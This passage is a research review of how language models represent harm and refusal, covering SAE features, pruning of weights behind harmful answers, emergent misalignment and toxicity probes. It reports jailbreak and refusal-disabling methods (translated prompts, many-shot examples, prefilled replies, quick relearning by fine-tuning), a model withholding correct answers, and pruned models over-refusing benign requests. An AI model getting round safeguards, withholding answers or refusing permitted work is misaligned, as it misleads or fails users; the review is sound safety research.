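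Jailbreaks provide a comparison that doesn't depend on steering. The researchers took disguised harmful requests that had worked and had GPT-4o rewrite them as openly harmful ones. When the model refused the open version, they compared its activations on the two versions. In Llama, the refusal features were 40% weaker on the disguised version and the harm features only 10% weaker, so the two sets can change separately. The separation was much less clear in Gemma, where the refusal features were 73% weaker and the harm features 49% weaker.

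### Features upstream of refusal

If specific harms feed a shared refusal signal, activating a feature for one harm should cause a refusal about that harm. Lee, Breck and Arditi (*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, 2025) tested this in Gemma 2 2B. They measured the strength of the refusal direction at layer 15 and used its gradient to find which small changes at layer 5 would increase it most. They then looked for SAE features that pointed the same way as those changes.

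Three test prompts were close to the border of refusal, but Gemma answered them normally. One asked how to run a lab experiment on a new bacterium. Adding an "infectious disease" feature to the prompt's tokens made Gemma refuse and mention a "potentially dangerous pathogen". On a prompt about getting a client to pay for a service, adding a "scam" feature made Gemma refuse to help with scamming people. On a question about hugging, adding a "sexual content" feature made it refuse to write sexually explicit material.

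The researchers applied steering only to the prompt, not the reply, so the features probably changed how the model interpreted the request. Adding the refusal direction also caused refusals, but the explanations could be odd. In the payment example, Gemma refused and then called asking for payment a legitimate business practice. Category features therefore seem both to help cause a refusal and to determine its subject.

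This experiment used three handwritten prompts and an arbitrarily chosen layer, so it shows that such features exist but not how often ordinary refusals depend on them. The search started from the refusal direction, so it couldn't have found a kind of harm that leads to refusal by another route. A commenter on the original post added that a model may start to refuse and generate a justification afterwards, which makes the wording of a refusal weak evidence about its cause.

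### Features that are inactive until others are suppressed

Attribution graphs leave out inactive features, which make up roughly 99% of features on any given prompt, according to *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026). Swain and Dutta argue that some of these features would respond to the request if other features weren't suppressing them, and that refusal can depend on the suppressed features. When a model fails to refuse, an attribution graph would miss this kind of suppression.

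In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found inactive refusal features by accident. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they searched for a small set of features whose ablation would make the model comply. They succeeded on about 70% of prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and 33% in Gemma 2 2B, using 110 features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. But 77 of the Llama features and 1,656 of the Gemma features were inactive on prompts where they were supposed to be critical.

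When the researchers left the inactive features out of the ablation, the number of successful prompts fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though ablating an inactive feature should do nothing. They explain this as a backup effect, in which ablating the active features switches on others that keep the refusal going. So if ablating one feature changes nothing, that feature may still contribute to refusal.

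In Llama, most of the backups probably aren't spare detectors of harm. About 74% of them became active on special tokens after the ablation, nearly all on the token that marks the beginning of the text. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations on the first token can't contain information about the request that follows. Yeo and colleagues had excluded this token because its activations are abnormally large and uninformative. The backups could still affect refusal, since later tokens can draw on the first one.

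### Withholding a correct answer

A model can also withhold information without openly refusing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025) describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 multiple-choice questions, each with two options. When researchers put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

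Claude still seems to represent the right answer in most of these cases. The researchers took a feature that is normally active on correct answers and compared its total activity on the two options. With the harmful statement present, the feature was less active overall but still more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases.

The failure happened when attention heads copied the answer from earlier tokens. A head scores each earlier token by comparing a "query" from the current token with a "key" from the earlier one, and copies more from tokens with high scores. Some heads normally pick out the correct option this way. In the harmful context, a "refuse-and-redirect" feature on the query side interacted with harm-detection features on the key side and lowered the scores, so the heads often chose the wrong option. Steering against the refuse-and-redirect feature alone restored accuracy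 to 93%.

The word "withholding" may suggest more deliberate behaviour than an accuracy of 48.1% supports. With two options, guessing would give about 50%, and a model that reliably hid the truth would score close to zero. The result looks more like interference with how the model normally chooses an answer.

The harm signal was harder to control than the refusal signal. Steering against a harm-detection feature on the correct option didn't reliably restore accuracy. Strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but the researchers had to steer at earlier layers and at more of them. They suggest that harm detection may be spread over many features and layers that feed a more concentrated refusal signal. The refuse-and-redirect feature interacted similarly with features for medical symptoms, where Claude tends to recommend a doctor. The researchers also found a similar pattern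 for requests to write fake invoices. The feature may therefore serve several kinds of caution, some unrelated to harmful intent. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

### A feature for the first word of a refusal

Even when one feature controls refusals, it may control something simpler than a decision to refuse. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied questions models couldn't answer, such as ones about events after their training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B's refusals nearly always began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff".

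An SAE broke the direction for these refusals into several features, including ones for apology, hedging and official-sounding language. Only feature 2191, which makes the word "As" more likely, had the causal effect. When Kazei added it on 30 questions the model had answered wrongly, the most likely first word became a refusal opening in all 30 cases. A feature for apologies was active on 97% of refusals, but adding it never made the model open with an apology.

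However, only about a third of the replies with a forced opening ended as refusals, and the rest went on to answer the question. Forcing the model to start with the same words without changing its activations gave about the same refusal rate, so feature 2191 apparently affects refusal only through the first word.

Kazei's refusals had nothing to do with harm, and larger models may behave differently. But the result is a reason for caution about the circuit studies, because Lindsey and colleagues, Yeo and colleagues, and Prakash and colleagues all used the word "I" to find refusal features. They also checked complete replies, so it is unlikely that all their features are only for an opening word, though some might be.

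### Why the number of features doesn't give the number of concepts

It might seem possible to settle whether harm is one concept by counting the harm features in a dictionary. The count depends too much on the dictionary. Suppose a model represents a harmful request about weapons as h + w, where h is one harm signal that all categories share and w is the subject of weapons. Both have length 1 and are orthogonal. An SAE whose features have length 1 can describe the request in two ways:

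| Features used | Activity of each | Total activity |
|---|---|---|
| h and w separately | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| One combined feature along h + w | √2 | about 1.41 |

Training penalises total activity, so it favours the combined feature if the dictionary has room for it. If the same happens for fraud and hate speech, the dictionary ends up with three specific harm features and no general one, even though the model has a single harm signal. A smaller dictionary might not have room for every combination and could keep h as a separate feature. Researchers call the replacement of one general feature by several specific ones in a larger dictionary feature splitting. A small dictionary can also lead to the opposite mistake, with one feature standing for several similar signals that the model represents separately.

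The search method affects the results just as much. Yeo and colleagues found seven shared refusal features in Gemma and ten in Llama, while Prakash and colleagues found 2,538 features that refusal depends on in Gemma and 110 in Llama. Only the second study found more in Gemma, 23 times as many as in Llama. Yeo and colleagues counted only features common to seven short lists, whereas Prakash and colleagues counted every feature that worked on any of 861 prompts. The shared core of refusal features that Joad and colleagues reported similarly depends on how long they made their lists.

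The features are not stable either. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. They also asked three people which kinds of harm a feature seemed to represent, and compared the majority answer with the kinds of prompt that activated the feature. The two matched only 13% of the time.

A general harm signal could also be in the part of a model's activations that a sparse dictionary misses. The dictionary in Kazei's study accounted for about half the variance. In Claude, error nodes fed the harmful-request features in the "B O M B" refusal, and unexplained components also interacted with the refuse-and-redirect feature in the multiple-choice study.

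### Counting neurons instead

A model's neurons, the units inside its MLPs, avoid some of these problems because their number doesn't depend on a dictionary. Researchers had largely given up on them because one neuron often responds to many unrelated inputs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

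Neurons can also detect harmful text without extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers selected neurons that detected it better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

But we can't count concepts by counting neurons either. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest, but that doesn't mean it has 20 times as many concepts of harm.

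One neuron can also take part in unrelated computations. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. If a neuron added "illegal" for both fraud and weapons, the computations for those two kinds of harm could still differ completely outside that neuron.

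## Pruning experiments on the weights behind harmful answers

Pruning, which sets chosen weights to zero, can test whether a model's answers about malware and hate speech rely on the same weights. It is a more direct test than counting features or neurons, which can't settle the question. Orgad and colleagues pruned a tiny share of a model's weights and found that the weights they identified using one kind of harm also mattered for the other kinds they tested. This is the best evidence so far that different kinds of harm share weights, although the shared weights may reflect what a model has learned to refuse more than harm itself.

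### Choosing which weights to remove

The method needs a harmful request and a harmful answer to it. The loss for that pair is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the answer, so a higher loss means a less likely answer. The gradient measures how fast the loss rises as a weight increases. Each weight then gets a score:

score = weight × gradient of the loss

Setting a weight to zero subtracts its own value from it, so the loss changes by roughly minus the score. For example, a weight of 0.2 with a gradient of −3 has a score of −0.6. Zeroing it raises the loss by about 0.6, which cuts the probability of the harmful answer to about 55% of what it was. Weights with negative scores therefore make the harmful answer more likely, and weights with positive scores do the opposite.

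Some weights with negative scores are just useful for writing English, and removing them would damage everything the model does. Orgad and colleagues therefore computed a second score on ordinary answers. They ignored its sign, because a large effect in either direction suggests that the model needs the weight, and they spared the weights that scored highest. Three invented weights show how the rule works:

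| Score on harmful answers | Size of score on ordinary answers | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.01 | set to zero |
| −0.6 | 0.90 | keep |
| +0.4 | 0.01 | keep |

The harmful examples were 412 requests from AdvBench, with answers from a copy of the same model in which the researchers had disabled refusals. The ordinary examples were 412 Alpaca instructions. In each model, the list of protected weights was at least ten times as long as the list of candidates for removal.

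The score is a linear estimate of the effect of zeroing one weight, and zeroing thousands together could have quite different effects. The evidence therefore comes from testing the pruned model.

### How much harmful output remains

In their main experiments, Orgad and colleagues used chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. They removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters. In a model with eight billion parameters, 0.0005% is about 40,000 weights.

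They scored answers with StrongREJECT, a classifier that gives 0 to a refusal or harmless reply and 1 to a fully compliant and specific harmful one. Unattacked chat models already score low, so the informative tests use jailbreaks. These are the average scores before and after pruning:

| Attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.080 → 0.001 | 0.078 → 0.006 | 0.103 → 0.006 |
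| Translated request with a known jailbreak prompt | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| 256 examples of harmful exchanges in the prompt | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

Pruning nearly eliminated harmful answers in most of these tests, but not for Llama when the prompt contained many harmful examples. With 16 examples, the pruned Llama scored slightly higher than the original (0.245 compared with 0.218).

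The hardest test combined two attacks. The researchers disabled refusal by pruning a different set of weights, and they prefilled the reply with a compliant opening for the model to continue. On AdvBench requests held back from the pruning data, the best settings still cut harmfulness by 92–97% while lowering factual accuracy by at most ten percentage points.

The results were much weaker on HEx-PHI, a separate set of harmful requests. The pruned models scored 0.35 (Llama), 0.13 (Qwen 14B) and 0.46 (Qwen 32B). The unpruned Llama scored 0.67, so pruning removed only about half of its harmful output. Pruning probably worked better on AdvBench partly because Orgad and colleagues used that dataset to tune the number of weights they removed. Even so, much of the ability to write harmful answers lies outside the pruned weights.

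When pruning does work under attack, the output is often incoherent rather than safe. One pruned Qwen model repeated the letter "I" in response to a request about poisoning food, and the pruned Llama kept repeating garbled warnings.

### The cost to other abilities

Pruning modestly lowered scores on standard benchmarks. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 0.68 to 0.64 in Llama and from 0.69 to 0.65 in Qwen 14B. Average scores on six reasoning and comprehension tests fell by four or five points.

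Pruning had a larger drawback that those benchmarks don't measure. Pruned models refused nearly every request that mentioned something harmful, including requests to explain the harm. Before pruning, Qwen 14B refused 1% of the requests for an explanation, and afterwards it refused 99%.

The over-refusal also spread to harmless questions. Orgad and colleagues wrote benign requests for financial advice, a subject close to topics models learn to refuse, such as insider trading. Llama's refusal rate on these requests rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered most of them, but the 14B model apologised first in 73% of cases and the 32B model in 46%.

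If the pruned weights were specific to harm, removing them should not have affected financial advice. A question about ordinary investing isn't harmful, but it resembles requests that developers train models to decline. The weights may instead help a model answer any request that it has some learned tendency to refuse, in which case they would be closer to representing policy violation than harm.

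### Pruning with one kind of harm and testing another

To test whether different categories of harm share weights, Orgad and colleagues pruned weights chosen using one category and measured answers in another. But the categories overlap. A request to write malware that steals personal data involves both malware and privacy violation, so pruning based on one category could affect answers in the other even if the model handled the two separately.

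They therefore had a language model label every AdvBench request with all the categories that applied. The categories were malware, hate speech, physical harm, privacy violation and adult content. For each pair of categories, they kept requests from the first that didn't also belong to the second, and checked the selection by hand. They cleaned the HEx-PHI test requests in the same way, and skipped any pair that left fewer than 50 requests for pruning.

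Pruning weights chosen from harmful answers in any one category substantially reduced harmful answers in all the others. For example, pruning weights chosen from malware answers also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. This is hard to explain if each category depends on a separate set of weights.

The sets of weights for different harm categories also overlapped. The researchers measured this with the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 100 weights with 20 in common have an index of 20/180, or about 0.11. In all three models, the harm categories' sets consistently overlapped more with each other than with the weights for answering TriviaQA questions, where the overlap was close to zero.

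TriviaQA is a weak control, though, because harmful answers in these datasets are often long sets of instructions, while trivia answers are short facts. The weights could differ because of the form of the answer. All the harmful answers also came from models with their refusals disabled, and may share similar phrasing for that reason. Sparing the weights that matter for Alpaca instructions reduces this problem, but a stronger control would use harmless answers that match the harmful ones in length and format.

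An experiment could also separate the effects of harmfulness from those of refusal training. Researchers could use answers to harmless requests that a developer's policy forbids to choose which weights to prune, then test whether pruning them reduces the model's output of malware and hate speech. If it did, the common factor would be that the policy forbids these requests rather than that they are harmful.

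### Comparisons with other weights

When Orgad and colleagues instead removed 40,000 random weights, matched to the chosen ones in number and size within each part of the network, neither harmfulness nor general ability changed.

The researchers also kept the top-ranked weights and removed the next group of similar size. This still reduced harmful answers, but by less than removing the top-ranked weights did. The difference was largest under strong attacks and in the Qwen models. So the ranking is informative, but there is no sharp line between weights for harmful answers and the rest.

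In a third comparison, the researchers tested whether the method would isolate any ability they chose, this time by removing the weights selected for answering TriviaQA questions. Factual accuracy and harmful output fell roughly in proportion. The method therefore doesn't separate every ability cleanly, but factual recall is a demanding comparison because harmful instructions need facts too. Orgad and colleagues accept that other abilities might separate as cleanly as harmful answers did. Tests on narrower abilities, such as writing poetry or giving legal advice, would show how unusual harmfulness is in this respect.

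*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) offers some independent support. It ranks parameters without using gradients and also reports that removing those tied to unsafe behaviour preserves the model's general usefulness.

### Generating, refusing, explaining and detecting

The same pruned models let Orgad and colleagues test whether losing the ability to write harmful answers also removes the ability to recognise harm. Because the models now refused almost everything, the researchers supplied the opening words of each reply, except when measuring refusal itself:

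| | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0–1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations of harm (1–5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Harmful requests correctly labelled | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests correctly labelled | 98% → 68% | 100% → 88% |
| Harmful requests refused | 85% → 99% | 100% → 100% |

Orgad and colleagues conclude that pruning leaves detection and explanation largely intact. The pruned models do still recognise harmful requests and can explain what is wrong with them. But the pruned Llama called about a third of harmless requests harmful, compared with 2% before pruning. This considerable loss of judgement fits with the over-refusal on financial questions.

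Pruning refusal weights had the opposite effect on behaviour. Llama's refusal rate dropped from 85% to about 10%, and its harmful answers became more frequent and more detailed. The model can therefore lose either the ability to refuse or the ability to produce harmful answers while keeping the other. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and use it to argue that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

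Refusing and judging were harder to separate. After refusal pruning, Qwen 14B recognised only 18% of harmful requests when the researchers chose the weights by one method, and 63% when they used another. Its explanations could also be badly wrong. When asked why a request to pirate software was harmful, one pruned version objected that "pirate software" might mean games about pirates. We wouldn't expect this damage from the activation studies that separated judging from refusing, but pruning is less precise than steering and may have removed weights that serve both.

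Pruning the ability to detect harm had different results in the two models. In Llama, the researchers couldn't remove it without also wrecking factual accuracy and coherence. In Qwen, pruning left most other abilities intact, but the model then answered "no" to nearly every question about harm, whether or not the request was harmful. It might have lost the ability to detect harm, or it might only have become strongly biased toward answering "no".

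The weights for the four abilities hardly overlapped, with a Jaccard index below 0.033 for every pair. Their locations also differed. Orgad and colleagues searched for the smallest run of consecutive layers in which pruning worked as well as pruning the whole model. For refusal, five to seven layers (11–16% of the network) were enough. For harmful answers, half of the layers were needed in Llama, and half was not enough in the Qwen models. The weights behind harmful answers are few but spread through much of the network, so calling them "a harm module" would be misleading.

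### When harmful answers become separable

Orgad and colleagues also asked whether safety training creates this separation. They pruned models from before and after chat training and recorded how much harmfulness they could remove for a given loss of factual accuracy. With prefilled replies and an accuracy loss of at most five percentage points, they removed 47.5% of the harmfulness in the pretrained Llama and 92.2% in the chat version.

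The contrast doesn't hold for the Qwen models, where reductions reached over 93% in the pretrained versions, about the same as in the chat versions. The pretrained models also refused 40–48% of harmful requests, and Orgad and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data already contained examples of aligned behaviour.

OLMo-3-7B gives a closer look because its developers published checkpoints from each stage. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it to prefer better answers to worse ones, and reinforcement learning follows. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness for a loss of at most ten percentage points in accuracy:

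| OLMo-3-7B after | Prefilled reply | Prefilled reply with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning works mainly by making the model refuse more, so most of the benefit disappears once refusal is disabled. After DPO, pruning also makes the model worse at writing harmful answers. The researchers infer that safety training first adds a refusal stage and later concentrates the weights for harmful answers into a smaller, more separable set.

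The jump at DPO depends on how much loss of accuracy is allowed. The paper's first version, from April 2026, allowed a loss of a tenth of the original accuracy, or between four and five percentage points for OLMo. Under that stricter limit, the reductions with refusal disabled were 29.2%, 36.6% and 29.3% for the three stages, so DPO made little difference. The result also comes from one family of checkpoints, in which the training data changed along with the method. Orgad and colleagues say a more controlled experiment is needed to establish whether DPO is responsible.

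How well pruning can separate harmful answers from general ability also depends on model size. In the Qwen2.5 chat models, it couldn't separate them at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion it could, but with a significant loss of general ability, and the separation was cleanest at 14 and 32 billion.

### Harmful answers and emergent misalignment

If all harmful behaviour depended on one set of weights, removing that set should also prevent emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. Orgad and colleagues tested this with three fine-tuning datasets: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. They counted a reply as emergent misalignment only if it was coherent, clearly misaligned and outside the subject of the fine-tuning data. For a model trained on bad financial advice, suggesting street racing to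 a bored user would count, but recommending a reckless investment would not, because the model was trained to give that kind of advice.

First they chose weights using the bad advice itself. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples, had it answer 1,000 further prompts, scored the weights on those answers, and removed the chosen weights from the original model. When they then fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples, it showed substantially less emergent misalignment. Weights chosen using bad advice on a different subject usually worked about as well, so bad medical advice and bad financial advice seem to share weights too.

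The pruned models did learn from the fine-tuning, since they gave bad advice within its subject as readily as unpruned models did. They differed only in how far the behaviour spread beyond that subject.

When the researchers instead removed the weights behind harmful answers before fine-tuning on bad advice, emergent misalignment fell only occasionally and by much less. The weights a model needs to answer a harmful request, such as one for malware, are therefore mostly different from those that lead it to volunteer harmful content on other subjects after training on bad advice. Both sets of weights appear to work across topics.

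This weakens the boldest reading of the paper. The first version, titled *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, argued that a single compressed mechanism for harm explains emergent misalignment. The revised version adds the test with harmful-answer weights and drops "unified" from the title.

### Relearning after pruning

The weights are necessary for many harmful answers but, as the opening section explained, not sufficient. They may also stop being necessary after further training. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on just 30 harmful examples, the models regained much of their ability to give such answers.

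They describe the recovery as partial because the new answers often had less substance than they appeared to. When asked for a tool that generates fake reviews, the unpruned model gave a full specification after this fine-tuning, while the pruned one gave only a name and a one-line description. StrongREJECT scored the two answers at 0.95 and 0.81. Ratings by a language model of how useful each answer would be to a malicious user showed a wider gap, with more low scores for the pruned models.

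StrongREJECT can also score a less harmful answer above a more harmful one. In one pair, a fine-tuned model's poem praising genocide scored 0.36, while its pruned counterpart's poem condemning genocide scored 0.47. Such errors make the scores of single answers unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain average drops as large as those in the main results.

Quick recovery after fine-tuning suggests that pruning leaves the underlying knowledge in place and interrupts one way of using it. Fine-tuning can repair that way or strengthen another. Different kinds of harmful answers might usually depend on the pruned weights without those being the only weights that could produce them.

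### A search for safety directions in the weights

A second study of weights seems to contradict the first. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked whether the changes that make a model safe occupy their own directions in its weights. Some defences against harmful fine-tuning rely on such directions to filter the harmful part out of an update and keep the useful part.

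Researchers compared a model's weights before and after alignment training, and used singular value decomposition on the difference to find the directions in which they had changed most. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. If the directions were specific to safety, they should have mattered for the harmful update but not for the maths one.

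Ponkshe and colleagues found that the alignment directions mattered for both maths ability and harmfulness. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, keeping a quarter of the directions gave a maths accuracy of 0.53, compared with 0.50 for a random choice, and a harmfulness score of 1.80 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.66. When they fine-tuned on a mixture of maths and harmful answers and removed the alignment directions from the update, maths ability and harmfulness dropped together. In all five Llama and Qwen models, the harmful update overlapped more with another update than with the alignment update. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning.

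Some of the figures suggest a partial separation. In Llama 2 7B, half of the alignment directions raised harmfulness by 0.87 above the aligned model, against 0.35 for a random half. Maths accuracy rose by 0.06 and 0.05 respectively. The harmfulness and accuracy scales aren't directly comparable, but the alignment directions seem to have helped the harmful update more than the maths one.

The two papers mostly don't conflict, because they tested different things. Orgad and colleagues looked for individual weights that a finished model uses to write harmful answers, excluding those it needs for other tasks. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for the largest changes that alignment training made. That method can miss a small but important change. Suppose training changes one weight by 10 and another by 1. The first change makes up 100/101 of the total squared change, or about 99%, even if only the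 second affects harmful answers.

Model size may also explain some of the difference. Ponkshe and colleagues studied models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and Orgad and colleagues found that harmful answers were impossible or hard to separate in Qwen2.5 chat models of that size. But size can't explain all of it, because harmful answers separated well in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo after DPO. The quick relearning after pruning is consistent with Ponkshe and colleagues' warning that blocking a few directions is unlikely to make a model safe against further fine-tuning.

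Orgad and colleagues' results conflict with the broadest reading of Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion, that no linear subspace of the weights separates harmful behaviour from useful behaviour. A chosen set of weights is a linear subspace, and setting those weights to zero is a projection. Orgad and colleagues found such a subspace for harmful answers in several models, though an imperfect one. Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments are evidence that the particular subspaces they built from alignment updates don't separate the two behaviours, but they don't rule out every other subspace.

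## Toxic language, dangerous knowledge and policy violations

Most experiments so far have compared harmful requests with harmless ones. Researchers have rarely studied toxicity, danger or policy violation alongside harmful requests in the same model. Much of the work on toxicity uses models that never learned to refuse anything, and the main study of policy rules is about legal compliance.

### How models produce toxic words

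The best-known account of toxicity concerns GPT-2 medium, a small model with no safety training. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on the model's last layer using about 560,000 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe was 94% accurate, and they used it to look for the parts of the network that produce toxic language.

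An MLP's output is a sum with one term for each neuron:

MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

Each v is a fixed vector stored in the weights, and each m measures how active the neuron is on the current token. Adding v to the residual stream makes some next words more likely, so researchers can list the words that a neuron promotes. The vectors most similar to the probe promoted swear words, insults or sexual terms. One promoted words like "delusional" and "hypocritical", while another promoted mostly obscenities. Subtracting a single toxic vector from the last layer lowered the average toxicity of GPT-2's output from 0.453 to 0.305, on a scale from 0 to 1.

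Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO to prefer non-toxic text, which lowered toxicity to 0.208. Tiny changes spread over many weights shifted the residual stream so that the toxic neurons became less active, while the toxic vectors barely changed. When they multiplied the input weights of seven of these neurons by ten, toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic vectors without removing them.

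*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) later confirmed that the vectors survive DPO but found that bypassing them explains little of its effect. The researchers took four models before DPO and set the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity in each to their average activity after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

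The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of them contributed less to toxicity, while the others contributed more. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, by whether a neuron's vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activity had been positive or negative. Changing all four groups together reproduced about 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and had a larger effect than DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral.

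Sorting neurons by two yes-or-no properties always produces four groups, so these groups aren't four mechanisms. Together they contain every neuron whose measured contribution to toxicity fell, so changing them all was almost bound to reduce toxicity.

The two studies are compatible. Making seven neurons far more sensitive can be enough to bring toxic language back, even if DPO didn't work mainly through those neurons.

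Toxicity may not be a single direction either. Yang and colleagues found that one neuron in GPT-2 could push towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that models trained on more toxic text represent toxicity in a less entangled way, and that later training can then reduce their toxicity more easily. A finding about how separate toxicity is from other concepts in one model may therefore not hold for a model trained on different data.

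### Offensive words and dangerous requests

Language models probably use different mechanisms to write offensive words and to recognise dangerous requests. A swear word is a choice of next token, which a single neuron can promote directly. Toxic text can follow even neutral prompts, as *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) points out. A polite request for bomb-making instructions contains no offensive words, so to recognise it as dangerous, the model must combine the subject with what the user wants. *CircuitSteer* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating toxicity mainly as a property of a text's content and refusal as a decision that the model usually makes at the first token of its reply.

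Writing toxic words also seems separable from knowing about them. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) used SAE features to steer Gemma 2 2B away from toxic output. The steered chat version could still explain the history of a swear word and why slurs are harmful, although some of the words came out censored. This evidence comes from reading the replies rather than scoring them systematically, but it resembles Orgad and colleagues' finding that a model can lose the ability to write harmful answers and still explain the harm.

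Comparisons between toxicity and harmfulness within one model are correlational. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, computed difference-in-means directions from 11 datasets in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and tested each direction on the others. These are the AUCs for ToxicChat, a set of user prompts labelled for toxicity, and three broader safety datasets:

| Direction computed from | ToxicChat | Aegis 1.0 | WildGuard | BeaverTails |
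|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.845 | 0.556 | 0.668 | 0.698 |
| Aegis 1.0 | 0.865 | 0.833 | 0.660 | 0.710 |
| WildGuard | 0.771 | 0.683 | 0.864 | 0.749 |
| BeaverTails | 0.732 | 0.603 | 0.830 | 0.810 |

The directions from the broader datasets detected toxic prompts fairly well, and the one from Aegis did slightly better than ToxicChat's own. The ToxicChat direction did worse on the broader datasets, especially Aegis. These results might mean that toxicity is one part of a wider harm signal. Alternatively, the directions may share little beyond a response to the same vocabulary, since a classifier that only counts words scores 0.903 on ToxicChat.

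Other studies use "toxicity" or "hate" to mean a kind of harmful request rather than rude wording. Shah and colleagues' nearly parallel probes for racial hate and weapons both came from questions asking for harmful help. *RepIt* (2025) reports that two small models represent requests for hateful content almost separately from other requests they refuse, and that larger models show more overlap.

In a causal test, researchers could steer a chat model along a toxic-word direction and check whether it still refuses polite requests for dangerous help. They could then steer it along a harmfulness direction and check whether it swears more or less. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

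### Hazardous subjects and harmful intentions

A harmless question can look dangerous because it contains an alarming word, as in "How do I kill a Python process?", or because it concerns a real hazard, as in "Which cleaning products must I never mix?" Many over-refusal tests rely on questions of the first kind, so they can't show whether a probe distinguishes a hazardous subject from a harmful intention.

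In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested the second kind with 450 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair share a subject and have a similar form, but only one asks for help causing harm. One might ask for help deploying malware, and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed them by hand.

Schwarz used AdvBench and Alpaca prompts to compute difference-in-means probes in five models, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests. On the main set of 70 pairs, the probes caught 94–100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69–99% of the harmless ones. Their AUC fell from at least 0.996 on ordinary test data to 0.70–0.86 on these pairs. But they flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless questions in XSTest, many of which use alarming words innocently. At these thresholds, the probes evidently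 responded much more to hazardous subjects than to alarming words.

The probes did carry some information about intention, because the harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83–93% of the pairs. Invented scores show how a probe can rank pairs well and still be a poor filter:

| Subject | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 9 | 8 |
| Lock-picking | 7 | 6 |

In both pairs, the harmful request scores higher than the harmless one, but no single threshold separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones. A threshold low enough to catch the harmful lock-picking request also flags the harmless malware request, because the subject affects the score more than the intention does. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using matched pairs, the average of the two error rates was 23–33%.

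Better training data helped a great deal. In three of the models, Schwarz fitted a more elaborate probe to about 3,000 requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. It ranked all 70 pairs correctly without training on any of them. Probes trained directly on matched pairs reached an AUC of at least 0.98 on held-out pairs, but a classifier that counted words reached 0.955 after the same training, so the language models that wrote the pairs may have given harmless requests a recognisable vocabulary.

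The comparison without matched training data is more informative. Word-counting classifiers trained on AdvBench and Alpaca scored only 0.54–0.57 on the 70 pairs, compared with 0.70–0.86 for the activation probes. So the activations contain information about intention that word counts don't capture, although a basic probe mixes it with information about the topic.

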